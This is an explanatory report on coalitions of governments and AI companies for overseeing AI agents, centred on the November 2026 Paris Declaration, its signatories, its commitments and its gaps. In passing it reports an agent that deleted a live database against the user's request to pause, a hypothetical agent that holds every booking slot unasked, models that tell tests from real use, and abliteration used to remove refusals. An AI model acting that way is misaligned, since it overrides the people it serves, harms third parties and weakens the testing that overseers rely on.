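# Coalitions of governments and leading AI companies for governing AI agents

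## AI agents, the companies that build them and the powers of governments

An AI agent is an AI system that plans and carries out multi-step tasks with little human intervention, using tools such as a web browser or a command line. A handful of companies train the models on which most agents run. Governments pass laws about these companies, and some have also begun to look for ways to work with them. One way is a coalition, a standing arrangement in which governments and companies both take on commitments but keep their separate legal powers. In November 2026, nine governments and nine companies signed the *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), which committed them to a framework for cooperation. How much a coalition could achieve depends first on who can monitor an agent and who can stop it.

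### What an agent does

Most agents are built around a large language model, a program trained on huge amounts of text to produce more text. A chatbot shows that text to a person and waits for a reply. In an agent, additional software called scaffolding picks commands out of the model's text, runs them and feeds the results back to the model, which then produces the next command. This repeats until the task is done or somebody stops it.

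The most popular agents can book appointments and buy things online, according to Just Security, an online journal of law and policy. For example, a user might ask an agent to book a dental check-up next week, after four o'clock, near her office. The agent checks her calendar, sees that she is free on Tuesday and Thursday, and searches for clinics. The nearest has nothing later than three, but the second has an opening at half past four on Thursday, so the agent fills in her name and telephone number. The clinic requires a deposit, so a sensibly configured agent stops and shows her the time, the address and the amount. Once she approves, the agent submits the form, adds the appointment to her calendar and tells her it is done. She gave one instruction and one approval, and the agent took perhaps a dozen steps that nobody had listed in advance.

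Many products are called "agents" but don't work like this. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) set four tests. A system had to do most of a task without continuous input from its user; accept a high-level goal and make at least three tool calls on its own to pursue it; have write access to a computer, so that it could change things as well as look them up; and handle vague instructions across a range of tasks. Of 95 candidates, 30 met these tests and others about reach and availability: 13 systems for automating office workflows, 12 chat applications with tools and 5 agents that operate a browser or a whole device.

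By late 2026 the best agents often finish software work that would take a skilled person a day or more. The evaluation group METR measures this by estimating how long a human expert would need for the tasks that an agent completes half of the time. That success rate may be enough for a programmer who checks the result, but it is too low for work in which a mistake could injure someone. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026), a report by the Beijing-based World Internet Conference with Chinese and Western contributors, notes that METR regards its own estimates beyond 16 hours as highly uncertain. The report also finds that agents are still too unreliable in complex real-world tasks.

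Agents can also cause harm more directly than chatbots. A chatbot can write malicious code, but a person has to run it before it does any harm. An agent can break into a website itself, as Staufer and colleagues point out. Some of what agents do cannot be undone, a concern that Partnership on AI's *Six AI Governance Priorities for 2026* puts near the top of its list. In July 2025, an agent on a coding platform deleted a company's live database although the user had asked it to pause changes.

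### From the developer to the third party

Five parties have a hand in the dental appointment, or feel its effects, and the user probably knows of two.

The first is the developer of the model. A frontier developer is a company that trains models at or near the highest level of capability. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a survey of the evidence by more than 100 independent experts, estimates that doing so from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars. There is no agreed threshold for the frontier. The World Internet Conference defines it by capability, with no fixed size or amount of computing power, so a company that stops improving its models can fall behind it. A developer that runs the model on machines it controls can log the text going in and coming out, if its agreements with customers allow it. It may not know who the user is, or what happened at the clinic beyond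 what the scaffolding sent back. But it can close one account, or withdraw the model and halt every agent that depends on it. Nearly all of the 30 widely used agents in the index by Staufer and colleagues run on OpenAI's GPT, Anthropic's Claude or Google's Gemini, so those three companies could switch off most of them.

The cloud provider rents out the computers. It sees accounts, bills and computing loads, but ordinarily not the content of its customers' work. It can cut off a machine or a customer, but doing so also shuts down everything else the customer runs there. Some companies, including Google, are both developers and cloud providers, and can combine what each role lets them see.

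The business that deploys the agent turns the model into a product. It decides which tools the agent may use and when a person has to approve a step, and it is usually in the best position to keep a full record of each page the agent opens and each form it sends. It can pause a single agent, or remove a single tool, without affecting anyone else's. In *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), Singapore's digital ministry advises these businesses to limit an agent's autonomy and access to tools, set checkpoints for human approval, and tell users what the agent can do. Businesses often lack the information they need to follow such advice. Partnership on AI, a non-profit whose steering committee includes people from companies and civil society, finds that developers document their models without a clear idea of what deployers need, and that deployers then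 struggle to explain the system's behaviour to users. Only four of the 30 indexed agents came with a published safety evaluation of the agent itself, rather than of the underlying model.

A user sees only what the interface shows her. She can refuse to approve an action or press stop if she is watching. The stop button is much less useful when an agent runs in the background, as browser agents can, because the harm may be done before she opens the window.

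The last party is the affected third party, here the clinic, which receives a completed form. Most indexed agents do not by default disclose to outsiders that they are AI, so the receptionist has no reason to suspect one. Suppose a fault makes the agent reserve slots at six clinics and cancel none. Each clinic can delete its own booking or block the sender, but it cannot stop the agent and does not know whom to call. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (2025) proposes shared technical systems that would trace an action to a particular agent and its user, shape how agents deal with one another, and detect and repair harmful actions. AI Frontiers' *The Challenges of Governing AI Agents* describes a related idea, identity numbers for agents that users and auditors could look up. The World Internet Conference assessed 24 countries and found that only about a third had reasonably stable arrangements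 for agents' permissions, for responsibility when agents go wrong and for tracing what they did.

An open-weight model removes the upper part of this chain. Anyone can download its parameters, the numbers set during training. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* says such models benefit research and commerce, especially where money is short. It also warns that they can't be recalled after release, that their safeguards are easier to remove, and that people can run them where no one is monitoring. If the user in the example had run an open-weight model on her own computer, the developer would have no log of the booking, there would be no cloud account to close, and only she could turn the agent off.

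### Misuse and loss of control

Misuse is harm that a person intends and uses an AI system to cause. Loss of control is harm from an AI system acting against the intentions of its developer and user. For example, a dentist who tells an agent to fill a competitor's diary with bookings under false names is misusing it. The same bookings would be a very small-scale loss of control if the agent made them unasked, because holding every slot was a reliable way to get one.

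Many specialists reserve the term "loss of control" for something much more serious. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* uses it only when AI systems operate outside anyone's control with no clear path to regaining it, and treats lesser failures separately as reliability problems. Based on evidence up to December 2025, it judged that existing systems lacked the capabilities to cause this, though they were improving in relevant areas. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, published in August 2026, however, sees early signs that highly autonomous, goal-directed systems are an imminent concern. It adds that people might deliberately release a highly autonomous system, starting a chain of events that no one could then stop, which does not fit neatly into either category.

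Misuse and misbehaviour that nobody requested need different defences. Companies can reduce misuse by knowing who their customers are, refusing dangerous requests and closing accounts. These measures do little when an agent misbehaves while carrying out an honest customer's innocent request. That risk calls for tests of how the system tends to behave when nobody has told it to misbehave, limits on the tools it can use, and a shutdown that works. Such testing is harder because models have become better at distinguishing tests from real use.

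An agent's ability to find flaws in software can contribute to both dangers, but it can also do a great deal of good. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes a competition in which an agent identified 77% of the vulnerabilities in real software, and agents have improved since. A hospital's engineers could have such an agent search their records system overnight and repair the flaws by morning, which is work most hospitals have never been able to afford. An attacker could use the same agent to look for flaws in the hospital's system, the electricity grid and the water company, and try to bring them all down together. Because both uses depend on the same search, a developer cannot simply remove the dangerous ability through training and keep the useful one. According to the report, it is uncertain whether attackers or defenders will gain more.

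The attacker could also be an AI agent. The *Singapore Consensus* says researchers should keep watching models such as Claude Mythos, an Anthropic model with a frontier-level ability to attack computer systems, in case they come to power agents that conduct cyber operations fully autonomously.

### What each side holds

Companies have their models months before the public does. They also have the logs and the engineers who know how to change a model's behaviour, and they can switch the models off. Outsiders see little of this. Of 240 entries on safety in the agent index (eight questions for each of 30 agents), 135 were blank because Staufer and colleagues could find no public information. Some of this information is missing because developers have an incentive to keep what they know from competitors. As a result, a company's statements about its own safeguards are hard to check from outside.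 The World Internet Conference makes this point, although several AI companies contributed to its report.

Governments can compel AI companies to act, which no company can do to a rival. Only governments can fine, search and arrest, and they can legally demand documents, forbid a release or order a product off the market. Courts can award the clinic compensation. Intelligence agencies may know which hostile groups are trying to get which tools, and states hold secrets about weapons that testers need in order to judge whether a model's answers are dangerous. States can also use diplomacy when an agent's user, server and victim are in three different countries, which is common enough. Partnership on AI's *AI Agents & Global Governance* lists election interference and disruption of critical infrastructure as cross-border threats. Governments that answer to voters also have a public mandate,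 which companies cannot get through engineering.

Some states have created government evaluators, public bodies that test AI models, to narrow the gap in knowledge between themselves and developers. Britain has its AI Security Institute, and the United States has the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). Their staff can form their own view of a model instead of relying on the developer's. But the model normally sits on a company's computers, so the evaluator needs either the company's consent or a legal power to access it.

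### How a coalition differs from other arrangements

Governments and AI companies already deal with one another in several ways, and it is easy to call any of them a partnership.

Under ordinary regulation, public authorities make rules that companies must obey. The European Union's AI Act, for example, sorts uses of AI by risk and sets duties for each level. Companies lobby over such a law and may help draft guidance under it, but it binds them whether or not they agree to it.

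An industry association has only companies as members. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum in 2023, and it publishes guidance on matters such as reporting incidents and securing agents. Governments can read the guidance but have made no promises in return.

The Council of Europe's Framework Convention on artificial intelligence, a treaty open for signature since September 2024, binds the governments that ratify it. Companies such as OpenAI cannot join, but each of these governments must make its own companies comply.

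A procurement contract is an agreement between a government and a company that a court can enforce. In June and July 2025 the US Department of Defense gave OpenAI, and then Anthropic, Google and xAI, contracts worth up to $200 million each. However, the government was acting as a customer, and the parties' obligations to each other cover only that purchase, so even excellent safety terms may do nothing for other buyers.

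In a coalition, governments and companies make promises about how they will treat the public and each other, and the arrangement outlasts any single purchase or meeting. One example is the Christchurch Call, which New Zealand and France launched with technology companies in 2019 to curb terrorist content online. Companies do not become public authorities by joining, and governments keep the right to legislate against fellow members.

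Coalitions differ considerably in how much say companies get. In some, companies supply information and obey rules that governments make. In others, companies help make the rules, an arrangement called co-decision. Co-decision brings in people who know how the models work, but it also lets firms help write their own restraints. This can lead directly to regulatory capture, where rules come to serve the firms they are meant to restrain.

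## The Paris Declaration of November 2026

The Paris Declaration on AI safety and security is a statement of about a thousand words on managing risks from the most advanced AI models. Political leaders and chief executives signed it on 9 November 2026, at a meeting that French President Emmanuel Macron held in Paris and by video. The French and Canadian governments call it the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security, which makes it easy to confuse with the 2018 Paris Call on cyberspace. The declaration contains no deadlines or penalties. Some of its promises are specific enough for outsiders to check, but many are not.

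### How it came about

Macron had been looking for partners on AI safety since at least the spring. In April he and Japan's prime minister, Sanae Takaichi, agreed to cooperate more closely on the safety and security risks of AI models, according to Japan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs (2026). In June, G7 leaders met the heads of AI laboratories at Évian. The Élysée's *Communiqué : réunion IA et sécurité* (2026) presents the November meeting as a continuation of the Évian meeting.

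There were several other initiatives in September. On the 21st, leaders from more than twenty countries called for stronger human oversight of the most advanced AI systems, but France did not sign, as Le Monde Informatique reported in *Appel à renforcer le contrôle de l'IA*. Two days later the UN Security Council met on AI, part of a sequence of events there that *Les Nations unies face aux puissances de l'intelligence artificielle* (Puel, 2026) describes as unprecedented. By the end of the month AI companies had signed a "moral" accord at the White House on policing themselves (Euronews, *Les géants de l'IA signent à la Maison-Blanche un accord "moral" d'autocontrôle*, 2026). In mid-October Macron devoted an entire session of his defence council to AI (Loupia, *Emmanuel Macron place l'IA au rang du nucléaire et de l'espace*, 2026).

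Three days before the Paris meeting, Intelligence Online's *Raout élyséen sur la sécurité de l'intelligence artificielle* (2026) described it as a gathering of European AI practitioners and researchers, but the final guest list was considerably more senior. The Élysée's *9ème édition du Forum de Paris sur la Paix* (2026) reports that about fifty people took part in the session, which coincided with the opening of the Paris Peace Forum, a yearly conference on international cooperation. They included the leaders of eight other countries, the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, and representatives of the UN and the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries. Sam Altman of OpenAI, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Arthur Mensch of Mistral also attended, as did researchers including the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio.

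The signatories credit several earlier efforts with laying the groundwork, including the Security Council meeting and a "Call for Control of Frontier AI Models". The call appears to be the September appeal by the twenty-odd countries, which France, the host of the declaration, had not signed.

### Who signed

The two official lists of signatories differ. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) lists six states, ten companies and four civil society organisations. The Dutch list, which Government.nl published on 10 November, has nine states and nine companies. Both include Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway, and the Dutch list adds Japan, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom. It omits Sakana AI, a Japanese developer, and all four civil society organisations. The Canadian government noted that the declaration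 remained open to new endorsements, which would explain the added states but not the omissions. News reports that count six countries and ten companies match the Canadian list.

Every government whose leader attended the meeting is on the Dutch list. The United States, represented by Bessent, was the only country that took part but did not sign. China and India are on neither list.

The companies on both lists are Anthropic, Black Forest Labs, Cohere, Domyn, Hugging Face, Microsoft, Mistral AI, OpenAI and Synthesia. OpenAI and Anthropic are clearly frontier developers, while Synthesia makes videos of artificial presenters and Hugging Face runs a platform where other people share models. Google, Meta and xAI did not sign, and neither did any Chinese developer. Without Google, the declaration covers only two of the three companies that could switch off most agents.

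Scott (2026), in *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security*, lists the United States, China, Google and Meta as absent, but neither Scott nor the Dutch government's text gives reasons. Governments' objections to a different declaration, at an AI summit in Paris in February 2025, are a poor guide to their positions in late 2026. The United States and Britain both declined to sign that declaration, and Britain has now signed the new one. In 2025, US Vice President JD Vance warned against "excessive regulation" and the British government cited "national interest", according to The Brussels Times' *Paris Summit*. India's absence is also hard to explain, because its prime minister co-chaired the 2025 summit. Google and Meta both made voluntary safety commitments at a summit in Seoul in 2024, as SecurityWeek reported in *AI Companies Make Fresh Safety Promise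 at Seoul Summit*, so they had no blanket objection to signing such promises at that time.

### What the signatories affirm and promise

In the declaration's opening, the signatories say they want advanced AI that is "safe, secure, useful, and widely available to all", which few people would dispute. They also observe that frontier models cross national borders, so the opportunities and risks are global. The rest of the declaration depends on the premise that no state, company or international organization "can solely manage all these risks".

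The claim is only that no single actor can manage all of the danger, so someone who thinks governments could manage nine tenths of it by themselves could still sign the declaration. The claim also leaves open who should make the final decision when a government and a company disagree.

The signatories next agree on the need for clear and predictable regulation, quick results in areas such as transparency and incident reporting, and rigorous evaluation standards. Two official versions, the Dutch text and the Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026), include "verification" among those areas, but the Canadian text does not. The word has little effect because it appears nowhere else in the declaration and no clause makes anyone responsible for verifying.

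In the first of three groups of commitments, policymakers, researchers and developers commit to creating a common framework for evaluating frontier models and managing their risks. It would focus on misuse, especially for cyberattacks and for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and on risks from growing autonomy, including loss of control. They also agree to publish the "non-sensitive findings" of their evaluations in a standard format and to create a public repository, which could hold testing tools, risk assessments and protocols for red-teaming (deliberately attacking a system to find its weaknesses). The signatories do not define "sensitive" or name anyone to decide what counts. They mention an international network for AI measurement and evaluation, which could help make methods and results easier to compare across countries.

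The second group concerns responsibility. The signatories commit to "strict compliance" with safety standards that national authorities have established or recognised, with oversight by those authorities and independent third-party evaluation. Policymakers recognise a need for laws that make clear who is responsible for large-scale damage, including cross-border damage, but do not promise to pass any.

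Developers promise more, though with heavy qualifications. They commit to disclose their models' capabilities, limitations and known risks. They will also support evaluation by qualified independent evaluators, "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk" and consistent with "existing practices and arrangements". A company that now gives evaluators a few days with a finished model could argue that it already complies. Developers make a firmer commitment to build mechanisms that can halt any model operations within their control, including during training and internal use. Covering these stages is useful because an agent working inside the company that built it can do damage long before any customer sees it.

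Developers also recognise the importance of continuous risk management, real-time monitoring for new capabilities and internal reporting lines that protect their researchers, but on these points they commit only to "working on" a clear governance structure with independent oversight.

The third group covers information sharing, reporting and early warning. Its opening sentence commits all signatories to such systems, but the language that follows is much weaker. The signatories "recognize the value" of agreeing on how to classify incidents and of sharing timely information about serious ones between companies, between governments or between the two. They also recognise the value of exploring whether a cooperation mechanism would help. In the last clause, policymakers make a more definite commitment to offer whistleblowers secure and confidential channels for raising concerns about systemic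 risks without fear of retaliation.

The declaration gives companies more say in some clauses than in others. The common framework looks like co-decision, since developers will help to establish it. The compliance clause puts national authorities in charge, but they may "recognize" standards as well as write their own. They could therefore adopt the common framework as their standard, in which case companies would have helped to write the rules that bind them.

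### Which promises an outsider could check

If nobody can check whether a company keeps a promise, the company has little reason to keep it once doing so becomes expensive. The table below sorts the commitments by how easily a journalist or a rival company could check them, starting with the easiest.

| Commitment | Who makes it | Could an outsider tell whether they had kept it? |
|---|---|---|
| Offer whistleblowers secure, confidential channels | Policymakers | Mostly. Anyone can find out whether a channel exists, though not how well it keeps secrets. |
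| Create a public repository of evaluation material | All signatories | Yes, once it opens. Without a deadline, delay is never clearly a breach. |
| Establish a common framework for evaluation and risk management | All signatories | Yes, once they publish it. The same problem with delay applies. |
| Publish non-sensitive evaluation findings in a standard format | All signatories | Partly. Readers cannot judge what the signatories hold back as sensitive. |
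| Comply strictly with standards that national authorities set or recognise | All signatories | Partly. Regulators can check where standards exist; everyone else depends on what regulators publish. |
| Disclose capabilities, limitations and known risks | Developers | Partly. An omitted risk is invisible unless someone else finds it. |
| Support independent evaluation | Developers | Partly. An evaluator can report a refusal, but the company can say the request was not appropriate. |
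| Build mechanisms to shut models down | Developers | No, unless the company lets someone watch a test. |
| Work on internal governance with independent oversight | Developers | No. Almost any activity counts as working on it. |
| Share information and early warnings | All signatories | No. Warnings may be confidential, and the text sets no minimum. |
| Strengthen technical cooperation | All signatories | No. The text gives no measure of success. |

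Promises with public results, such as a website or a published framework, are the easiest to check. It is hardest to check promises about what happens inside companies, where the first signs of trouble with a new model are likely to appear. Some of these internal promises could easily be made checkable. For example, a developer could halt its internal agents in front of a government evaluator, who would then publish how long it took and whether anything kept running. The declaration does not require such a drill, but any signatory could arrange one quickly.

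### What the text leaves out

The word "agent" does not appear in the declaration. This is a little surprising, because Scott traces the growing concern among political and industry leaders to rogue agents that have tried, sometimes successfully, to hack businesses and governments. The passages on growing autonomy, loss of control and "AI control incidents" come closest, and they could cover an agent that breaks into another company's network. But the declaration gives specific duties only to policymakers and developers. It includes a general principle that everyone in the AI ecosystem is responsible according to their role, but does not explain what this means for a business that deploys an agent or a cloud provider that rents out the computers. Nor does it set out whom a victim, such as a dental clinic with six false bookings, should call.

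On testing, the signatories refer to standards across a model's whole life, but they do not say that anyone must test a model before release or what test result should prevent release. In this respect the declaration is weaker than the commitments made in Seoul in 2024, when 16 companies, one of them Chinese, promised not to develop or deploy systems whose risks they could not sufficiently reduce, as Computer Weekly reported in *AI Seoul Summit*. The Paris signatories cite the Seoul commitments with approval, so the companies that made them have not withdrawn them, but the signatories do not repeat the promise. The day after the Paris meeting, a summit on children at the Peace Forum produced commitments to test AI tools for children in advance, according to the Élysée, but the declaration contains no commitment as direct as this about frontier models.

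The declaration's passage on open-weight models is cautious. Developers acknowledge the danger of people removing safeguards, including by "abliteration", a technique that alters a model's parameters so that it stops refusing requests. They say it is important to address this danger while preserving the benefits of open-weight development, but do not say how. The promise on shutdown does not cover downloaded copies, because it applies only to operations within the developer's control. Stronger wording might have deterred some companies from signing, since Mistral and Black Forest Labs release open-weight models and Hugging Face distributes them.

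The declaration has even less on sharing benefits. The signatories open with a wish for AI that is "widely available to all", but they promise no access to models, computing power, money or training for countries that lack them. They do want evaluation methods and results to be accessible in different regions, which could help a government with few specialists. The declaration offers Sierra Leone, by far the poorest of the nine states, shared knowledge about the risks of frontier models but no help in using them.

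### Reception and follow-up

Macron presented the outcome as a success, writing on X that participants had committed to better independent and public assessment of the most advanced models, better sharing of alerts after serious incidents, and accountability for developers, according to Open Magazine's *Macron Sets Out Three AI Safety Priorities*. His summary covers the right topics but makes the promises sound somewhat stronger than they are. The signatories commit to independent evaluation only "where appropriate", and on incidents they mostly recognise the value of doing more. Macron also claimed to have obtained commitments from everyone, although the United States took part without signing.

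Some safety researchers also backed the text. The Canadian list includes LawZero, the AI safety organisation that Bengio leads, along with SaferAI, AI Safety Connect and the French research institute Ifri. Their support suggests that people who worry about catastrophic risk thought the declaration was worth having, though they may not have thought it sufficient.

*AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that CeSIA, a French AI safety group, objected that the declaration lacks teeth. The article also notes the absence of shared limits on risk. The declaration itself indeed sets no penalty for a signatory that ignores it. Scott also questions how anyone will enforce the commitments and how effective they can be without the United States and China.

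Defenders could reply that enforcement belongs to national authorities, and that the companies have now promised to comply strictly with whatever standards those authorities recognise. That promise could matter in a country that has recognised a standard but not yet made it law, since a signatory that ignored the standard would be publicly breaking its word. But it has no effect until the authorities act, and they can be slow. According to Loupia, when Macron held his defence council on AI in October, almost two years after the EU's deadline, security obligations for French companies were still waiting on a cybersecurity bill that the National Assembly had not debated in full session.

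The declaration does not provide for a second meeting, a secretariat or a progress report. The signatories left the common framework, the standard format, the repository and the question of an incident mechanism to later work, without saying who will do it. Other meetings may take up some of these tasks. Takaichi wants to hold an AI summit in Japan, a plan that Macron supported in April. Britain intends to take international AI norms to the G20 in 2027, according to Libnanews' *Sécurité internationale de l'IA* (2026). At the end of November, the UK Prime Minister's Office named that plan the "Manchester Compact" in *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026). It is to cover human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial use. Britain will put many of the same questions to the United States, China and India, which belong to the G20 but did not sign in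 Paris.

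## The argument that neither governments nor companies can manage AI alone

The Paris signatories say that no state, company or international organization can manage all the risks of frontier models alone, but they barely argue for it. The fuller argument, as company heads, officials and researchers make it elsewhere, runs roughly as follows:

1. Managing advanced AI takes knowledge of the systems, the ability to change them, authority to compel people, legitimacy, and reach across borders.
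2. Governments lack the knowledge and the ability to change the systems.
3. Companies lack the authority, the legitimacy and the reach, and competition pushes them to rush.
4. Neither can get what it lacks soon enough.
5. Therefore governments and companies must act together.

Legitimacy means an accepted right to decide on other people's behalf, for example about how much risk to accept for faster medical research. The argument also depends on the fourth premise, which usually goes unstated, because a party that can acquire what it lacks doesn't need a partner, just as a town that can buy a fire engine doesn't need to partner with the next town to get one. The conclusion is vague, because "acting together" could mean anything from sending a regulator test results to voting on its rules.

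People outside the Paris group hold a similar view. The World Internet Conference, for example, concludes that no single country or actor can "easily cover" the whole chain from identifying a risk to responding to an incident. The word "easily" leaves open that a rich state could do so with great effort.

### What governments know

Governments have some knowledge of frontier models. In December 2025, the UK AI Security Institute published a report on its evaluations of more than 30 frontier systems. Tests like these show how a model behaves when experts try to make it do dangerous things. They reveal much less about how the company trained the model, how often early versions misbehaved inside the company, or what the next model will be able to do.

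People who can run such tests are expensive. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) writes that Anthropic advertises entry-level jobs at around $400,000 a year, while competitors offer top engineers eight- or nine-figure pay. Karpf predicts that outside evaluators who work on a developer's premises, earning a fifth of what the staff around them earn, will eventually apply for jobs there. Civil servants who test models face the same temptation to join a developer.

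In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, a June 2026 essay, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, also argues that regulators often lack the information to make good decisions about complicated trade-offs, and that it can be hard to foresee what a technology will do until it is too late to manage it easily. He admits that companies have a version of this problem too. When Anthropic fixes a list of safety requirements in advance, minor items are likely to take up 95% of the effort while some of the biggest risks are left off the list. But a company can rewrite its list the next month, whereas a legislature may need years to change its rules.

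The broadest evidence on governments comes from the World Internet Conference, which assessed 24 countries, of which 13 have high incomes, eight have upper-middle incomes and three are poorer. Its researchers searched laws, official announcements, membership lists and other public records up to 31 August 2026 to answer 130 yes-or-no questions about each country, such as whether it has an official channel for reporting AI incidents. They used the answers to grade each country from S (the best) down to D on 22 indicators, grouped into six dimensions. A country with an S or an A has "relatively stable arrangements" for that indicator. The table shows one of the more common arrangements and one of the rarer ones in each dimension.

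| Dimension | More common | Rarer |
|---|---|---|
| Institutions and organization | Setting and updating standards: about two-thirds of countries | Laws, policies and ethical rules: more than half |
| Technical safety and evaluation | Safety research: nearly half | Control over how companies deploy AI: about one-fifth |
| Verification and compliance | Independent verification: more than 40% | Reporting incidents and near misses: about a quarter |
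| Monitoring, warning and response | Spotting signs of risk: about two-thirds | Emergency response and recovery: about 40% |
| Accountability and ecosystem governance | Agents' permissions and traceability: about a third | Deciding who is responsible for what: about a quarter |
| Coordination and capacity building | Taking part in international bodies: more than half | Cross-border warnings and joint exercises: under 30% |

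Governments have made more progress on standards and conferences than on controlling the release of AI systems or dealing with accidents. The researchers link the uneven progress in safety research and adversarial testing to the need for specialist teams, steady funding, and tools that take years to build up. High-income countries are better prepared overall, and the poorest group of countries is especially weak in technical evaluation.

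Some of these figures make governments look weaker than they are. To get an A for control over deployment, a country's authorities must have suspended, withdrawn or restricted an AI system since the start of 2024. A government with a strong law that it has not yet needed to use can get no more than a B, so the one-fifth figure reflects practice more than legal power. Other figures probably overstate what governments do, because the researchers counted the actions of a country's companies as well as those of its ministries. A developer that publishes its own adversarial tests, for example, can raise its home country's grade.

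The researchers also warn that an arrangement may exist even where they found no record of it, and they do not combine the grades into a ranking. Of the nine states on the Dutch list of Paris signatories, the sample includes only Canada, France, Japan and the United Kingdom. Within those limits, the assessment supports the second premise as a description of most governments today. It gives much less support to the fourth, because money, staff and practice could close most of the gaps in the table.

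### Whose law reaches the computers

A government can regulate only the people and machines its law reaches. Frontier models need enormous numbers of specialised chips. *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (Abecassis, Barry and colleagues, November 2025) estimated that the United States had about 75% of the world's AI computing power, China 15% and the European Union 5%.

The research group Epoch AI has produced newer estimates, based largely on customs records and reported in *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距* (何, 2026). By these estimates, the United States has 72% of the AI computing power acquired worldwide since 2022, and 78% of the power added in the first half of 2026. China has about 18% of the chips but only about 10% of the computing power, because it relies more on weaker chips and faces export controls. Scott Bessent, who represented the United States at the Paris meeting,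 expects the American share to reach 80% by 2028, according to *US to have 80 per cent of global computing power by 2028* (IANS, 2026).

The shares depend on what one counts. Wu Hequan of the Chinese Academy of Engineering puts the United States at 46% and China at 21% of overall global computing capacity (Li 2026, *China's share of global computing capacity likely to reach 30% by 2030*). The narrower measures are more useful for frontier AI, and the United States is far ahead on all of them.

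Companies own most of this hardware. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together held 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63% at the start of 2024. Only 32 countries host data centres with the computing power for advanced AI development, and more than 150 have none, according to *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025) from the ITU, the UN's telecommunications agency. Yet people in nearly 150 countries use AI, according to GZERO Media's *AI is global, but its powerhouses aren't* (2026).

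In most of the world, a ministry that wants to stop a harmful agent can fine the local business that deployed it or order internet providers to block a website. But the model usually runs on a machine abroad, so the ministry has to ask a foreign company, or that company's government, to turn it off.

A government with a small share of the world's chips can still influence AI companies. The European Union has only about 5% of the world's computing power, but it can set conditions for selling AI to its 450 million people, and few companies would give up that market lightly. Sierra Leone's market is too small to give it that influence. The United States has far more influence, because its law applies to OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, which have their headquarters there, and to most of the hardware. But it can neither order a Chinese developer to withdraw a model nor recall an open-weight one.

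The second premise is therefore true of Sierra Leone, largely true of the Netherlands, and doubtful for the United States, which could get much of what it lacks by passing a law.

### Could a state hire, build or take over?

Governments have often acquired new expertise. A state that took AI seriously enough could hire its own experts, build its own models or take over the companies.

Hiring is the cheapest of these, and Britain and the United States have already done some of it. But a government that hires more staff still needs a law or an agreement to get access to a developer's model, logs and training records.

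Abecassis and colleagues, who include Yoshua Bengio, argue for mid-sized economies building frontier AI models together. They concede that one such economy probably could not develop a frontier model by itself, but a group could pool computers, data and researchers, as European countries did for the physics laboratory CERN and the aircraft maker Airbus. Of the 100 most-cited AI researchers, 87 come from or work in countries other than the United States and China, so the group could try to persuade some of them to return home. It might also find customers in industries that need unusually reliable AI. They think the pooled computers would probably be enough to produce frontier models within a few years, but keeping up afterwards would probably take significantly more money.

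Such a project would make its members less dependent on American and Chinese companies and give their officials first-hand knowledge of how developers work. But it would not let them change anyone else's model. If an agent running on GPT broke into a Dutch hospital, a European model in a European data centre would do little to help stop it. The project would also add another competitor, and ministers who had promised voters a success might be as tempted as companies to skip a test.

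A government that took over an AI company would control the models themselves. In practice, only the United States could take over the leading American developers, and only China the Chinese ones. The engineers might resign, and competitors abroad would keep developing AI. A more serious problem is that the government would then be inspecting itself. Amodei worries that a government with very capable AI could use it for mass surveillance, or to command automated weapons that would obey unlawful orders trained soldiers might refuse. Amodei has an obvious interest in keeping Anthropic private, but a single institution controlling both the police and the most capable AI would be dangerous regardless of that interest.

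These replies weaken the argument but do not refute it. Most governments would need years before they could manage AI alone, and the one or two that might manage it sooner could do so only by gathering a dangerous amount of power. If AI were developing slowly, the delay would matter little because governments could simply train more people, so the argument for haste depends on the belief that AI is developing fast.

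### What companies lack

A company can refuse to serve an attacker, but it cannot stop the attacker from switching to a competitor's model. Competitors could agree on common precautions, but Felstead (2025), in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, explains that antitrust law, which forbids competitors to collude, makes American developers nervous about cooperating on safety. For example, if several companies agree to pause development when a model crosses a danger threshold, a court might treat this as an agreement to restrict output. Sharing details of an accident could also mean sharing commercially sensitive information. Felstead argues that the possibility of a lawsuit can deter companies even when their fears are unfounded, and proposes that the US government create legal protection for such cooperation.

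Companies disagree about how serious an obstacle antitrust law is. Sam Altman has said OpenAI does not need to wait for legislation or an antitrust exemption before addressing safety, according to ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026). OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models in 2025, so at least some cooperation is possible now, though an agreement to slow down together is legally riskier than exchanging test results.

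The third premise is only half right about reach across borders, because companies and governments each have a different part of the reach that managing AI requires. OpenAI can withdraw a model from every country in an afternoon, which no government can do. But it has no legal authority abroad, so it cannot arrest the person who misused the model or require a foreign developer to withdraw its own. Governments have legal authority at home but must rely on treaties and goodwill elsewhere.

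Legitimacy is harder to measure. No one elected the heads of AI companies, and their shareholders can replace them for being too cautious. But some governments have a weak mandate too. In Bahrain, which signed in Paris, the king appoints the cabinet. A company's decision can be sensible without being legitimate. If Anthropic decided that the world could tolerate a 1% chance of a disastrous cyberattack, people could object that the decision wasn't Anthropic's to make, even if 1% were a reasonable figure.

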